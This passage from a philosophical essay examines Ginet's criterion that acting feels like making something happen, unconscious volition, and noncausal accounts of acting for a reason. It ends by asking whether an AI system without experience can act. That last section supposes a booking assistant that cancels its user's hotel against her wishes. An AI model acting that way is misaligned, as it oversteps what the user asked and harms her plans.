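A man who paces his kitchen while talking on the telephone may later be surprised to hear that he was walking. On Ginet's criterion, he walked only if he willed the exertions of his legs and this willing felt to him like something he was making happen. If he walked without that feeling, the actish quality is not necessary for action.

The case of the surgeon's electrode raised the question of whether the actish quality is sufficient, which is separate from whether it is necessary. A philosopher can accept either claim without the other. Bayne noted in 2008 that someone who identifies the experience of trying with trying itself must deny that anyone could have the experience without trying. But there might still be tryings that nobody experiences.

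An act could lack the actish quality because the person doesn't experience it at all, or because she experiences it as not her own doing, such as an urge that comes over her. Philosophers have mostly debated the first possibility, unconscious willing. Some kinds of mental illness seem to provide examples of the second.

### Three views of unconscious willing

Bayne (2024), in *Against Unconscious Volition*, argues that volitions are always conscious, meaning that there is always something distinctive it is like to have one. He counts Ginet as an ally, but allows volitions a wider range of contents than Ginet does. For Bayne, a volition is a representation that initiates and guides behaviour, and its content can be pouring a cup of tea as well as moving one's arm in a certain way.

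Mele and the philosopher David Rosenthal think that volitions can be conscious or unconscious. Mele usually speaks of intentions to act now, which Bayne takes to be roughly the same as volitions. The idea is not Freudian, since, as a reviewer of Mele's *Effective Intentions* points out, Mele is not suggesting that an unconscious agency works against the conscious mind.

Rosenthal (2008), in *Consciousness and its function*, argues that what a volition does depends on its content. A volition to flex the wrist tends to make the wrist flex because that is what the volition is about, whether or not the person is aware of it. He therefore thinks an action can be intentional even if the volition behind it is unconscious. In his general theory of consciousness, a mental state is conscious because the person has a further thought that she is in that state. Since the state can occur without the further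 thought, any volition could in principle be unconscious.

Ginet can't accept this theory, because it makes the feel of a volition depend on something outside the volition. Bayne replies that the theory is a scientific proposal, and that nobody can establish it just by reflecting that people are conscious of their conscious states. Following Ernest Sosa, he suggests that people may be conscious of their conscious states only in the sense that they smile their smiles, where the smile is not what the smiling is about.

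Rosenthal also appeals to Benjamin Libet's experiments, in which people flexed a wrist whenever they chose. They reported becoming aware of the urge or decision about 200 milliseconds before moving, but electrical activity in the brain had begun to build up about 350 milliseconds before that. Rosenthal identifies this activity with a volition that only later becomes conscious. Bayne answers that the activity may be a mere urge, or, as Aaron Schurger and his collaborators have argued, may play no significant part in causing the movement.

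In *The illusion of conscious will* (2007) and later papers, Carruthers went further than Mele and Rosenthal and argued that people never consciously decide to act. He thinks people learn about their own decisions much as they learn about other people's, by interpreting evidence, which in their own case includes mental images and silent speech. On this view, a woman who silently says "I'll take the job" infers that she has decided to take it, without being directly aware of deciding. Bayne points out that Carruthers bases this view on how human minds are organised, and does not claim that conscious willing is impossible for every mind.

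Shepherd, in *The apparent illusion of conscious deciding*, examines the evidence that people make up stories about their own decisions. In a study by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, participants judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best. They favoured the pair on the right by almost four to one, but none mentioned its position when explaining the choice. Shepherd replies that people can be ignorant of what influenced a judgement without being unaware of making it. He imagines a father, Dan, who gives the last ice cream sandwich to his daughter because he pictures how happy she will be. Dan generally favours her, and he later insists that she deserved it. He is wrong about some of the causes of his decision, but he may still have been conscious of making it.

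Carruthers also cites an experiment in which people chose which index finger to move while a magnetic pulse stimulated the brain's motor areas. Of those who moved within 200 milliseconds, 80 per cent moved the finger on the side opposite the stimulation. Carruthers says that the pulse caused the movements and that the participants mistakenly reported deciding on them. Shepherd objects that the pulse affected only the fast responses, and that the researchers do not say what participants reported about deciding. The pulse may have settled the choice for people who were already close to choosing that finger. Shepherd claims to show only that Carruthers has not ruled out conscious decisions.

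If decisions are never conscious, Ginet must conclude that they are not acts. Carruthers (2025) also denies that decisions are mental actions, so his view of decisions is no longer a counterexample to Ginet's criterion. But he counts the spontaneous thoughts of a wandering mind as mental actions, along with ideas that seem to come out of the blue. The word "Tuesday" might then be the woman's act even if it pops into her head while she is washing up and it seems to her that she did nothing. Ginet treats unbidden thoughts as clear examples of things that are not actions. To persuade Ginet, Carruthers would need to show that the woman did something, and not just that her brain produced the word in much the same way as it produces deliberate silent speech.

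### Bayne's argument that volitions must be conscious

Bayne argues from three premises that unconscious volitions are impossible. The first is that a volition belongs to the person as a whole. Deciding to walk along a beach is something a person does, whereas the computations that guide her feet between the boulders belong only to parts of her. The second is that a mental state belongs to the person only if it can contribute to what Ian Phillips calls "central coordinating agency", which for Bayne means that it can make rational contact with her judgements, desires and intentions. The third is that only conscious representations can contribute in this way.

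Bayne takes it as self-evident that volitions belong to the person, and most people who believe in volitions would probably agree. The requirement of central coordination is more disputable, but it is one of the two standard ways of distinguishing what belongs to a person from what belongs to her parts. The other appeals to consciousness, which would assume what Bayne wants to prove. The argument therefore depends mainly on the claim that only conscious representations can feed central coordination.

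Bayne supports this claim with evidence about perception. Unconscious perceptions can speed up or slow down people's thinking, but people seem unable to reason with what they have perceived until they become conscious of it. In Ned Block's phrase, experience seems to "grease the wheels" of access to information. Bayne thinks the same is true of volition.

An experiment by Larry Jacoby seems to fit this view. Participants saw a word such as "reason", then the letters "rea", and had to complete them with any word except the one they had just seen. They mostly succeeded when they had consciously seen the word. When it appeared too briefly for them to notice, they tended to write it down. The unnoticed word influenced them, but they could not use it to follow the instruction. Rosenthal replies that participants were trying to avoid a word they had seen but did not think they had seen one, so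 writing "reason" did not seem to them to break the rule. His explanation is plausible, and it doesn't require that unconscious states be outside rational control in general.

Bayne also draws support from a case of tragic forgetting. Pete usually takes his son to kindergarten on the way to work, but today he has to look after him at the office. Preoccupied with work, he parks the car and leaves the boy asleep in the back, in the middle of summer. Pete knows his son is there, but the knowledge doesn't come to mind when he needs it. Bayne takes this to suggest that consciousness helps make such knowledge available. But Pete's knowledge didn't become active at all, consciously or unconsciously, so the case can't show whether unconscious activation would have been enough.

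All this evidence concerns human beings, so it can't establish that unconscious volition is impossible. Bayne calls a state conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, so his premise that only conscious states are available for central coordination is not true by definition, as it would be if he counted every available state as conscious. He states the premise without restricting it to human beings, but he supports it with a generalisation about human perception, which he extends to volition by analogy. That support does not show whether the premise holds for minds built differently from ours.

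There is also reason to doubt the analogy between perception and volition. A perception can inform a person's choices only if she can draw on it in her reasoning. A volition comes later, when she carries out what her beliefs and intentions favour, so it might respond to everything she knows and wants even if she could not reason from it. Rosenthal adds that thoughts and desires are rational because their causal relations fit their contents, and he sees no reason why this should require consciousness. People sometimes work on a problem without being aware of it, and the solution comes to them later.

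Even if every volition is conscious, some may lack the actish quality, because a person might experience a volition as an urge. One could try to rule this out by definition. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agents' experience and knowledge* considers thinking of volition as the conscious aspect of action, which would make it a feature of everyone's experience and not a philosopher's invention. That would guarantee that volitions are conscious, but not that every action includes one.

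### The anarchic hand

Patients with an anarchic hand make movements that look purposeful but conflict with what they want. The hand may lift a cup of tea that the patient knows is too hot to drink, or take hold of the steering wheel while he is driving. Patients complain that the hand "will not do what I want it to do" and use the other hand to restrain it.

Something in the patient's brain must represent a goal, since the hand does things like turn a door knob or lift a cup. If this representation were a volition, it would seem to be an unconscious one, but Bayne denies that it is a volition because the sight of an object triggers the movement and the patient's knowledge and intentions do not affect it. Bayne compares the patient with a man who has resolved to avoid sugar but reaches for a doughnut at an office party. That man would keep his hands in his pockets if someone told him that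 the doughnut was poisoned, or offered him a million dollars to resist it. As far as Bayne knows, neither would stop an anarchic hand, and the patient would have to sit on it to restrain it.

Ginet must also say that the patient does not lift the cup, since it does not seem to the patient that he is making anything happen. This is only a small problem for Ginet. The patient would agree, and so could a causal theorist, because the patient intended to leave the tea alone. Ginet has to accept that a movement can be directed at a goal without being anyone's action, but so does everyone else who denies that the patient lifts the cup.

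Bayne and Ginet both deny that the anarchic hand's movements are the patient's actions, Bayne because the movements are isolated from the patient's beliefs and intentions, and Ginet because they lack the actish quality. The difference matters for patients with utilization behaviour, who also can't inhibit their responses to objects but don't disown them. If each movement feels to these patients like their own doing, Ginet must say that they are acting. Bayne's reason seems to count against saying so, at least when the movements are equally isolated from the patients' beliefs and intentions.

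### Absent-minded and expert action

Kent Bach uses the term "minimal actions" for things such as pacing while lost in thought, doodling on a pad and tapping one's fingers during a conversation. These are harder for Ginet to explain than the anarchic hand because people seem to do them, even when they hardly notice doing them. Ginet could deny that the man in the kitchen was acting, or say that the man's willing had a faint actish quality.

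Bayne gives a good reason not to deny that the man was acting. The man would have stopped pacing if he had seen a venomous snake in the corner, so his walking was sensitive to what he knew and wanted in a way that an anarchic hand's movements are not. Denying that he acted would also exclude much everyday behaviour from action. Felletti (2023) observes that people typically perform habitual actions without having in mind what they are doing. Felletti discusses habits as a challenge to the causal theory, because the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions do not seem to play a significant role in them, so habits are not a special problem for Ginet.

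Bayne therefore says that the man has a background awareness of his pacing. Ginet says the same about an ordinary walk, and adds that a person would notice if the sense of making the movement happen were missing. But noticing its absence wouldn't show that the sense had been there all along. Someone who notices a refrigerator's hum only when it stops may have been hearing it faintly the whole time, or his brain may have been registering it without his hearing anything. Similarly, the man's brain might monitor his walking unconsciously and produce an experience only when something goes wrong.

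Doodling raises a further difficulty. A woman may look down at her pad and find that she has drawn a boat. Ginet says that when a person acts, it seems to her that she settles what form her act takes, but it did not seem to this woman that she settled on a boat. On his narrow account of volition, however, she need not have willed a boat, only the force that her fingers exerted at each moment. The drawing can therefore surprise her even if each stroke felt like her own.

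The same narrow account makes expert performance harder to explain. Some writers claim that experts are barely or not at all aware of their skilled movements, and that attending to them can spoil the performance. Bayne replies that experts still know what they are doing, without having to watch themselves. In his view, skill changes what a person is aware of. A beginner at the piano has to attend to each finger, whereas an expert can will a whole phrase. The representations that control her individual fingers then no longer count as volitions, because they belong to parts of her.

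Ginet can't use this explanation because he holds that nobody can will a whole sequence of exertions at once. His pianist has to will the force of each finger as she plays, and her willing must feel like her own doing throughout. Ginet treats volition as a continuous activity, so she need not have a separate experience for every note, but her experience would have to change as quickly as her fingers do. If she is thinking only about the shape of the phrase, it is hard to see how she could confirm that she also had this experience.

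An agent's memory would not settle whether she had acted without the experience of acting. David Armstrong described a long-distance truck driver who "comes to" and can't recall the last stretch of road. Bayne points out that the driver may have been aware of his driving and forgotten it. The driver's later report is therefore poor evidence for either side.

### Willing that nobody notices

In *Volition, Intention, and Responsibility*, Audi discusses the complaint that people do not notice all the willing that volitional theories require. The legal philosopher Michael Moore had answered it by considering how people acquire skills. A learner must consciously direct each bodily movement. Moore thinks it reasonable to suppose that the same mental states still cause the movements once the skill is familiar, though the person is less aware of them.

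Audi thinks Moore relies too heavily on how people learn. Someone may need a shovel to dig trenches in a waterlogged yard, but the trenches then drain the water without it. Similarly, a pianist may need to prompt herself while learning a sonata but not after she has learned it. Even without this objection, Moore's reply would not be enough for Ginet. If awareness of a volition had vanished rather than merely receded, the volition would no longer have the actish quality, and Ginet could not count it as an act.

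Audi also doubts that every action needs a volition to start it. He imagines Mary waiting to drop a key down a stairwell to someone below. She watches it swing from its tag, and when it comes to rest above the person's hands, she lets go. Seeing the key come to rest seems to trigger her letting go. Audi allows that she might have had to will the movement if her fingers had gone to sleep, but he sees no need for a volition in the normal case. Ginet would say that she wills the release either way but overlooks her willing when it goes smoothly. Neither description seems clearly more faithful to the experience.

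Looking for the experience more carefully may not help, because looking can produce it. Suppose a man is slicing meat without thinking about it, and someone asks whether he is trying to slice it thin. Audi suggests that he may then begin to will the knife in that direction and become conscious of an effort to guide it. If he then answers yes, his answer would not show that he was willing anything before the question. And if Bayne is right that the experience usually stays at the edge of awareness, failing to find it would not show that he lacked it.

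Ginet's claim could still be true. A woman absorbed in a novel may faintly feel the chair against her back, although she would have trouble proving it. The more serious problem is that Ginet has a reply to every proposed counterexample. He can say that the quality was too faint to notice if the person clearly acted, or that the person did not act if the quality was clearly missing. These replies would make his criterion impossible to refute unless something besides the criterion determined when each was appropriate.

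A fair test would need a movement that was sensitive to what the person knew and intended, which would give us a reason to call it an action without appealing to how it felt. The person would also have to be attending closely and sincerely deny that the movement felt like her own doing. If such a case occurred, neither of Ginet's replies would be very convincing.

### Delusions of control and inserted thoughts

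Some people with schizophrenia seem to come close to meeting these conditions. *A Cognitive Account of Agentive Awareness* mentions delusions of control in discussing disorders in which the awareness of acting may be missing where one would expect it. A man with such a delusion may say an outside force is moving his hand, though, unlike an anarchic hand, it may be doing just what he meant it to do. Suppose a doctor asks him to pick up a comb. He picks it up, and would have picked up a brush if she had asked for that instead. He is watching his hand closely, and he says he did not move it.

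If Ginet takes this report at face value, he must say that the man did not pick up the comb. That is hard to accept, because the movement fitted the man's understanding of the request and his intention to comply with it. A causal theorist can say that the man picked up the comb but that his illness took away his sense of having done so, which seems the more natural description.

Ginet could say instead that the man's willing had the actish quality but his delusion led him to misdescribe it. This is possible, since people with delusions do misjudge things. But it is hard to know what would count as evidence that the quality was missing if an attentive and sincere denial does not.

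A better reply for Ginet uses his distinction between willing an exertion and perceiving one's arm exert force. Perhaps the man wills to pick up the comb, and it seems to him that he makes this willing occur, but the movement of his arm does not seem to come from it. His denial would then be about the arm's movement, not the willing. This reply is testable, because if it is right, careful questioning should reveal that such patients still experience themselves as trying. It does not obviously fit patients who say that someone else controls their impulses, or even their will.

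Such patients are also a problem for McCann. His evidence that deciding is active is that nobody experiences it as something that happens to them, even under compulsion, but someone who sincerely says that another person is making his decisions appears to be an exception. McCann can still say that the man intentionally willed to pick up the comb, however it felt to him.

People with *thought insertion* say that someone else has put thoughts into their minds. Ginet can deny that having such a thought is an act, as he does for any thought that comes unbidden. But the lack of an actish quality does not explain the delusion, because a song that comes into a person's head also lacks it, and she doesn't usually conclude that someone else put it there. Something more is needed to explain why the patient does, but Ginet's criterion was never meant to explain this.

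Inserted thoughts are more of a problem for Ginet if they fit what the patient is trying to do. Imagine a man who sets himself to add up a bill in his head. The figures come in the right order and he reaches the correct total, but it seems to him throughout that someone else is supplying them. Ginet would have to say that the man set himself to do the sum but did not say any of the figures to himself. Strawson would find nothing strange in this, since he describes his own thinking similarly. But Ginet regards silently saying a word as a clear example of action, so he would have to conclude that the man's illness had turned a series of acts into things that merely happened to him.

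## Whether a volition can be done for a reason that does not cause it

The man who picks up a comb because a doctor asked him to has a reason for picking it up, even if his delusion leads him to deny that he picked it up. A causal theorist can say that having this reason caused his act. Ginet and McCann think that a volition or decision can be done for a reason without having a cause, so they need another account of what connects the reason with the act.

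In *On Action*, Ginet responds to what he considers the most widely supported argument against his view that free actions are undetermined. The argument is that people do free actions for reasons, and that only a determined event can be explained by reasons. Ginet accepts the first claim and rejects the second. He calls his own account of these explanations "anomic" because it doesn't require a law of nature connecting the reason with the action. He could have avoided determinism by saying that reasons cause actions without necessitating them. But he later argued that a free action must have no cause, so his view requires that reasons explain free actions without causing them.

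### Davidson's challenge

Davidson held that a person's reason for an action consists of a "pro attitude", such as wanting something or feeling obliged to do something, and a belief that the action will serve that attitude. Together they show what the person saw in the action. But Davidson wrote in 1963 that someone can have a reason for an action and perform the action, "and yet this ...".

Suppose a man visits his aunt in hospital. He is fond of her, and he also hopes to inherit her house and believes the visit will help. Either the fondness or the hope would make the visit sensible. If he goes only because he is fond of her, the hope is not a reason for which he goes. A theory of acting for a reason has to explain what makes this true.

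The obvious answer is that his fondness caused him to go and his hope did not. Speaks (2004) says in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* that Davidson's main argument for this answer is that there is no real alternative. Some of Davidson's opponents held that a reason explains an action by placing it in a familiar pattern, but the visit fits the pattern of a greedy nephew as well as a fond one. Fritts describes a related difficulty in *Reasons Explanations (of Actions) as Structural Explanations*. If explaining an action only means making sense of it, an explanation can be useless, but it is unclear how it could be false.

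"Because" also usually introduces a cause. In a dissertation defending agent causation, Joseph Martinez gives the example that the moon affects the tides because its gravity pulls on the earth. It would be surprising if the word worked quite differently in explanations of what people do.

In Fritts's reconstruction of Davidson's argument, the conclusion is only that causation is the *best candidate* for connecting reasons with actions. A noncausal theorist can therefore answer the argument by finding something else that distinguishes the reason a person acted on from the other reasons she had.

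### Ginet's two conditions

Ginet's answer appeals to what the person intends while she acts. In an example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts from him, a woman has left her glasses in a room where a friend is sleeping. She wants the glasses. She also wants to wake her friend, because she would like his company, but she knows he needs sleep and so also wants not to wake him. She goes in, believing that this will help her get her glasses and wake her friend.

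According to Ginet, it is true that she went in because she wanted her glasses if she meets two conditions:

1. Before going in, she had a desire to get her glasses.
2. While going in, she remembers that desire and intends of her going in that it satisfy the desire, or help to satisfy it.

She also wants to wake her friend, and she may be fully aware of this desire as she opens the door. But Ginet says she does not act on it unless she intends her going in to satisfy it. She may expect to wake her friend without intending to, just as a dental patient may expect the drill to hurt without going there to be hurt. If she intends her going in to satisfy both desires, she acts on both.

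The intention is distinct from her volitions, which concern only the force her body exerts at each moment. She wills each step for the sake of the glasses because she has this intention while she wills it.

Ginet's conditions do not require the desire to cause anything, though The Information Philosopher notes that he allows a reason to cause the action it explains. Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, says that Ginet rejects the causal account of reasons only for free actions. In 2008 Ginet was willing to consider it for unfree ones. This division would be awkward because Ginet thinks that a free act and an unfree one can feel exactly alike, and the same intention could accompany both. If "because she wanted her glasses" referred to an intention when the act was free and a cause when it was unfree, the woman might be unable to tell which she meant.

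One advantage of Ginet's account is that it explains how people know their own reasons. Davidson accepted that people usually know their reasons without evidence, but Speaks points out that Davidson did little to explain how anyone could know about a cause in this way. On Ginet's account, the woman knows why she is going in because she knows what she intends by it.

### When the other desire does the causing

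Causal theorists, including Mele, object that the woman could meet both of Ginet's conditions even if her desire for the glasses did not help cause her to go in. If her desire to wake her friend caused her to go in instead, Mele would deny that she went in because she wanted her glasses, but Ginet would have to say that she did.

Mele's view is easier to accept if we add that she would have found another pretext if the glasses had been in her pocket, and would have stayed outside if she had not wanted company, because the glasses then look like an excuse. But what she would have done otherwise is not a reliable test of her reason. Fritts gives the example of a woman who buys eggs at a stand because she is attracted to the person who runs it. She plans to make omelettes and mistakenly believes that this is why she is going. If she had known that the other person would be away, she would still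 have gone, because the omelettes would then have been reason enough.

Fritts uses this example to examine her own theory, but it also raises a problem for Ginet. The woman remembers that she wants omelettes, and she seems to intend her trip to the stand to help her make them. If so, Ginet's conditions imply that she went because she wanted omelettes, but Fritts describes the case as one in which that was not her reason. Ginet could reply that she had two reasons and recognised only one, which is plausible if she goes home and cooks. He could also say that she only thought she had this intention, but then people would know their own reasons less easily than his account suggested.

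Causal theorists have a difficulty of their own, because a desire can cause an action without being the reason for it. Suppose the woman's desire to wake her friend makes her so restless that she decides to fetch her glasses and read. The desire helps cause her to go in, but she doesn't go in in order to wake him. Causal theorists therefore say that a reason must cause the action *in the right way*, as they do about Davidson's climber. Speaks asks whether this leaves Davidson's "because" as unexplained as his opponents' version. Schroeder, in *Reasons, Causes, Desires, and Dispositions*, considers the problem insurmountable.

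Even if causation by a desire isn't enough, it could still be necessary, which is all that Mele's objection requires. The two sides seem to have only conflicting intuitions about this. Those who think a desire can't be why the woman went in unless it helped cause her to will reject Ginet's account, and those who think her purpose is whatever she means to achieve will accept it. Ginet defended his account again in 2008, and Clarke (2010), in *Because She Wanted To*, replied that this defence did not deal with the main problems. Ginet answered Clarke in 2016.

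A case from Martinez gives Ginet some support. Juan is on a date when he passes someone collecting for UNICEF. He could donate to impress his date or to relieve suffering, and he donates to relieve suffering. We would ordinarily praise him for this, but suppose it was his reason only because it, rather than impressing his date, happened to cause his donation. Martinez thinks Juan then seems less praiseworthy, since he had no control over which reason caused him to donate. Martinez is criticising the view that an agent and her reason jointly cause her action, but a similar worry arises for other causal theories.

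Ginet can say that Juan's reason depends on what he intends by donating, which seems more up to him. But this may make it too easy to have a good motive, since a vain man can't stop acting from vanity just by intending his donation to relieve suffering. Martinez does not adopt Ginet's account and concludes that an agent-causal theorist should treat acting on a reason as a basic relation.

### Problems with the intention

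McCann does not think that reasons are causes, but he objects to Ginet's conditions because someone can have an intention of the kind Ginet describes and fail to carry it out. Suppose a man gets up to answer the telephone. He also wants to shut the window, and as he gets up he intends his getting up to help him do that. After the call he forgets about the window and sits down again. Ginet's conditions imply that he got up because he wanted to shut the window. It seems more accurate to say that he got up to answer the telephone, meaning to shut the window while he was up.

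Ginet could insist that the man got up for both reasons, but he would still need to explain how carrying out an intention differs from merely having it while acting. A causal theorist can say that a person carries out an intention when it causes and guides the action, but Ginet can't say this about a free action.

Another objection is that Ginet's second condition requires the agent to think about her own desire. The woman might go in intending only to get her glasses, without thinking about her desires. A three-year-old who goes into a room to get a ball presumably has no intention about satisfying a desire, yet he goes in because he wants the ball.

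The child is not strictly a counterexample, because Ginet offers his conditions as sufficient, but not necessary, for acting on a desire. But if few people meet them, most free actions will still lack a noncausal explanation. Ginet took up this worry in 2016, asking whether his condition is met often enough for responsible, uncaused actions to be as common as we would like to think.

He could weaken the condition by leaving out the desire and requiring only that the woman intend to get her glasses by going in. Capraru describes Ginet's view roughly this way. In his example, Amelie has reasons to see both Carol and Steve in Chicago. If she intends to meet Carol by travelling there, meeting Carol is a reason for which she travels. Leaving out the desire changes little, since anyone who intends to get her glasses normally wants them.

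The simpler version still does not explain how the woman acquired her intention. Presumably she formed the intention to get her glasses because she wanted them. If Ginet explains this "because" by a further intention, he will have to explain how she acquired that one, and so on without end. Even if people sometimes acquire intentions for no reason, the woman may have stood at the door and weighed her need for the glasses against her friend's need for sleep, in which case she had a reason for forming the intention she did. Ginet therefore needs a different account of decisions, and by 2008 he had one similar to McCann's.

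### McCann's account of deciding for a reason

McCann makes the reason part of the decision. On his view, the woman decides to go in for the reason that it will get her glasses if she is aware of that reason and, in deciding, forms an intention to go in *for the sake of getting her glasses*. If she had instead formed an intention to go in for the sake of waking her friend, she would have made a different decision, even though she would still have gone in.

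This avoids two of the problems with Ginet's original conditions. The woman's intention is about her glasses, not about her desire for them. There is also no regress, because McCann holds that deciding is intentional by its own nature and the reason is already part of what she decides, so she needs no further intention to connect her decision with her reason.

Duncan explains that, for McCann, a reason is the content of a desire, not the state of desiring. When Booth decided to kill Lincoln, his reason was the content "would that I kill Lincoln". A content is not an event, so it may seem the wrong kind of thing to cause a decision. But a causal theorist can reply that Booth's *having* the desire caused his decision, which could be true even if McCann is right about what reasons are.

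Cases like Mele's arise here too. Suppose the woman decides to go in to get her glasses, but her desire for them plays no part in causing her decision. Causal theorists will deny that she decided for that reason, and McCann will say that she did. Including the reason in the content of her decision therefore does not reduce their disagreement.

A more serious problem for McCann is that people sometimes decide for many reasons at once. Mele raised this objection in 2003 against a similar account. Suppose a woman accepts a job after a month of thought because of the salary, the shorter commute, the pension, two people she would like to work with and a dozen smaller things. It is implausible that she forms an intention to take the job for the sake of every one of these.

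McCann could say that she decides to take the job for its advantages, without listing them. But suppose she also counted the new office's good canteen as an advantage, although it was no part of why she accepted. An intention that refers to the job's advantages in general can't distinguish the canteen from the salary. Davidson's challenge then arises again, because McCann has not said what makes the salary a reason she acted on and the canteen merely a reason she had. A causal theorist can say that the salary helped cause her decision and the canteen did not, even if she had neither in mind when she finally decided.

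This objection does not depend on Mele's intuition about desires that play no causal role. McCann could reply, as Ginet does, that his account gives only a sufficient condition, but he would then have no noncausal account of many of the decisions people give the most thought to.

McCann must also connect the reason for the woman's decision to her volitions, since she could decide to go in for her glasses and then will her steps for some other reason. He holds that she adopts her intention's goal and acts for its sake. This describes what she does, but it does not explain in other terms what it is to act for the sake of something.

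Fritts offers a noncausal account that does not mention intentions. She builds on "naïve action theory", the view that a person's reason for an action is a larger action that includes it. A cook cracks eggs because she is making omelettes, and the woman goes into the room because she is fetching her glasses. People often explain actions this way, and the explanation does not require the woman to have a thought about her own desires, as Ginet's second condition does. But as she goes through the door, her movements could be the start of fetching her glasses or of waking her friend, and it is hard to say which larger action she is engaged in without mentioning what she intends.

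### Why people so often do what they have reason to do

Capraru defends the causal theory but thinks Ginet has met Davidson's original challenge, so he offers a different argument for the theory. People often do what they have reason to do, and others can use those reasons to predict their actions. Someone who knows that the woman wants to read and can't do so without her glasses can predict better than chance that she will get them. Capraru thinks the success of such predictions would look like an enormous coincidence unless reasons tended to cause actions.

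Ginet can partly explain why actions match desires. On his account, someone who acts on a desire must already have had it, so there will always be a desire that fits the action. But this doesn't explain why the woman goes in at all, or why people are more likely to do something when they have stronger reasons to do it.

Capraru considers several replies. A noncausal theorist could say that the match between reasons and actions is just a fact about people, or that a common cause produces both. Capraru finds the first improbable, and thinks that nobody has yet identified a suitable common cause. The theorist could also say that intentions cause actions and that people form their intentions in light of their reasons. This leaves open why intentions match reasons. Answering that reasons cause intentions would mean accepting the causal theory. McCann couldn't give that answer anyway, since he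 holds that people form intentions in decisions that reasons do not cause.

Ginet and McCann might say that reasons make actions more likely without causing them. Whether they can say this depends on what causation is. On some theories, a cause is just something that makes an event more likely, or something without which the event would not have happened, so reasons would probably count as causes. Noncausal theorists therefore need a stronger notion of causation, on which a cause produces its effect.

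McCann may find it harder than Ginet to explain how a volition can be done for a reason that does not cause it. Duncan reports that McCann uses Hume's criticism of necessary connection to argue that explanations of free actions can be as rational as explanations of other events. But if causation is only regular succession, without necessary connection, then reasons would seem to cause the actions that regularly follow them. To avoid this, McCann would have to say what causation involves beyond regular succession.

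Capraru claims only to have shifted the burden of proof to noncausal theories, not to have refuted them. But his argument is harder to dismiss than Mele's case, because it relies on a fact about human behaviour that both sides accept. It also leaves room for a compromise, on which reasons generally cause actions but the person's intention determines which reason she acted on. Capraru objects that someone who holds this view must explain why the reason picked out by the intention is also the one that causes the action. Perhaps a desire that moves someone to act usually does so by leading her to intend to satisfy it. Ginet could accept this explanation for unfree actions, but to accept it for free ones he would have to give up his claim that they have no causes.

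## Whether a system without experience could act on these accounts

If we know that a traveller has to be in Leeds by noon, we can predict fairly well which train she will book. We can predict an AI system's choice in the same way if she leaves the booking to it. The system finds that the 9.05 is full, buys her a seat on the 9.35 and corrects the time in her calendar. Suppose the system has no experience. It has changed her plans for what looks like a good reason, but did it book the seat in the same sense that she would have?

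Ginet's mark of a simple mental act is phenomenal by definition, since the actish quality is what an event is like for the person. McCann's marks are harder to classify, because he holds that deciding is spontaneous and intentional by its own nature and describes neither feature in terms of experience.

### Whether McCann's mark requires experience

McCann writes that in deciding he intends to decide exactly as he does. In a line Shepherd quotes, he says he intends to reach "precisely the objective that is put in place by my decision". On this view, someone who decides to sell his car intends to end up with the aim of selling it. Whether a system without experience could do the same depends on what kind of thing this intending is.

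McCann's explanation of what the man intends in deciding mentions an objective but no experience. McCann does appeal to how deciding feels, but only as evidence that it is active. One could still suppose that the man's deciding is intentional because he is conscious of settling on the sale, but that interpretation goes beyond what McCann wrote. If it were right, a system without experience could never decide anything.

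Alternatively, the intending might consist of content that refers to itself. The man's state would have a content like "by this very decision I acquire the aim of selling the car". Ginet gives volitions content of this kind. Such content requires experience only if all content does. If content doesn't require experience, a machine could easily have a self-referring state. The booking system might store a record that means "this record makes the 9.35 the current goal". But storing the record probably wouldn't be enough to make the system's choice intentional, because a software fault could have produced the same record.

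McCann's position also seems to rule out this interpretation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that intending one's own decision is neither part of the content of the intention one forms nor a further intention. It is therefore not obvious which state could have the self-referring content.

The remaining possibility is that the intending is a basic kind of activity, which someone may or may not feel. This fits best with McCann's claims that the intentionality of deciding does not consist in a relation to anything else and that spontaneity is irreducible. Human beings might always feel this activity even though it does not consist in the feeling. On this view, a lack of experience would not by itself prevent the booking system from deciding on the 9.35.

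But this interpretation gives no reason to think that the system decided. People recognise the activity in themselves because deciding feels active. Finding it in a machine without experience would require another description of it, which is hard to provide if, as McCann claims, the activity is irreducible.

### From no experience to no action

Ginet's criterion leads to a definite answer:

1. Every action is, or begins with, a simple mental act of the one who acts.
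2. Every simple mental act has the actish quality.
3. The actish quality consists in what an event is like for someone, so no event in a system without experience has it.
4. Therefore, a system without experience performs no actions.

Ginet asked what it is for a person to act, and his examples in *On Action* are things that people do, so applying his criterion to machines is an inference. The inference is valid, and it would remain valid if the system had arms and legs. Ginet does not require a body for action, as his example of opening a door by silently saying "Open sesame!" shows.

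The conclusion also applies to *philosophical zombies*, imaginary beings that function exactly like people but have no experience. A zombie could walk into a room, come out with its glasses and explain that it needed them to read. On Ginet's criterion, it would not have fetched them. Many people will find this hard to accept, but others will think that fetching, in the full sense, requires awareness of doing it. Ordinary language is little help in deciding between these views, because people also say that a dishwasher cleans the plates.

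Ginet can still say that the traveller booked the seat. She acted when she asked the system to book it, and on his account her actions can include the further effects of her volitions. The philosopher Sven Nyholm similarly proposed in 2018 that we should understand what such machines do as collaborations that humans initiate, supervise and manage.

This works well while the system does what the traveller wants. But suppose it also cancels her hotel because it has worked out from her calendar that she will be home by evening, when she wanted to keep the room. Ginet could say that she cancelled it unintentionally, just as a woman who opens a door can unintentionally wake a baby with the draught. Unlike the draught, though, the cancellation looks purposeful, even though it served no purpose of the traveller's. Ginet would have to say either that it only looked purposeful or that something can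 have a purpose without being anyone's action, which he already needs to say about a patient's anarchic hand.

The argument does not rule out that existing AI systems act, because it leaves open whether any of them has experience. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) argue that there is a realistic possibility of conscious AI by about 2035. One theory they consider, global workspace theory, associates consciousness with a system that gathers information from specialised parts and broadcasts it back to them. They found no clear barrier to building such a system with existing methods.

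"Taking AI Welfare Seriously" also quotes a 2023 estimate by the philosopher David Chalmers, one of its co-authors. He thought it reasonable to give at least even odds that within a decade there would be sophisticated systems with features such as senses, models of themselves and unified agency, and at least even odds that such systems, if they existed, would be conscious. Together these make the overall probability 25 per cent or more. This figure is a judgement about which theories of consciousness might be true, but it is high enough that one can't simply assume that AI systems lack experience.

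On Ginet's account, a system could act only if it had a sense of making something happen. A system that had something like sensations of colour but lacked this sense could book trains without ever acting.

### Limiting the criterion to persons

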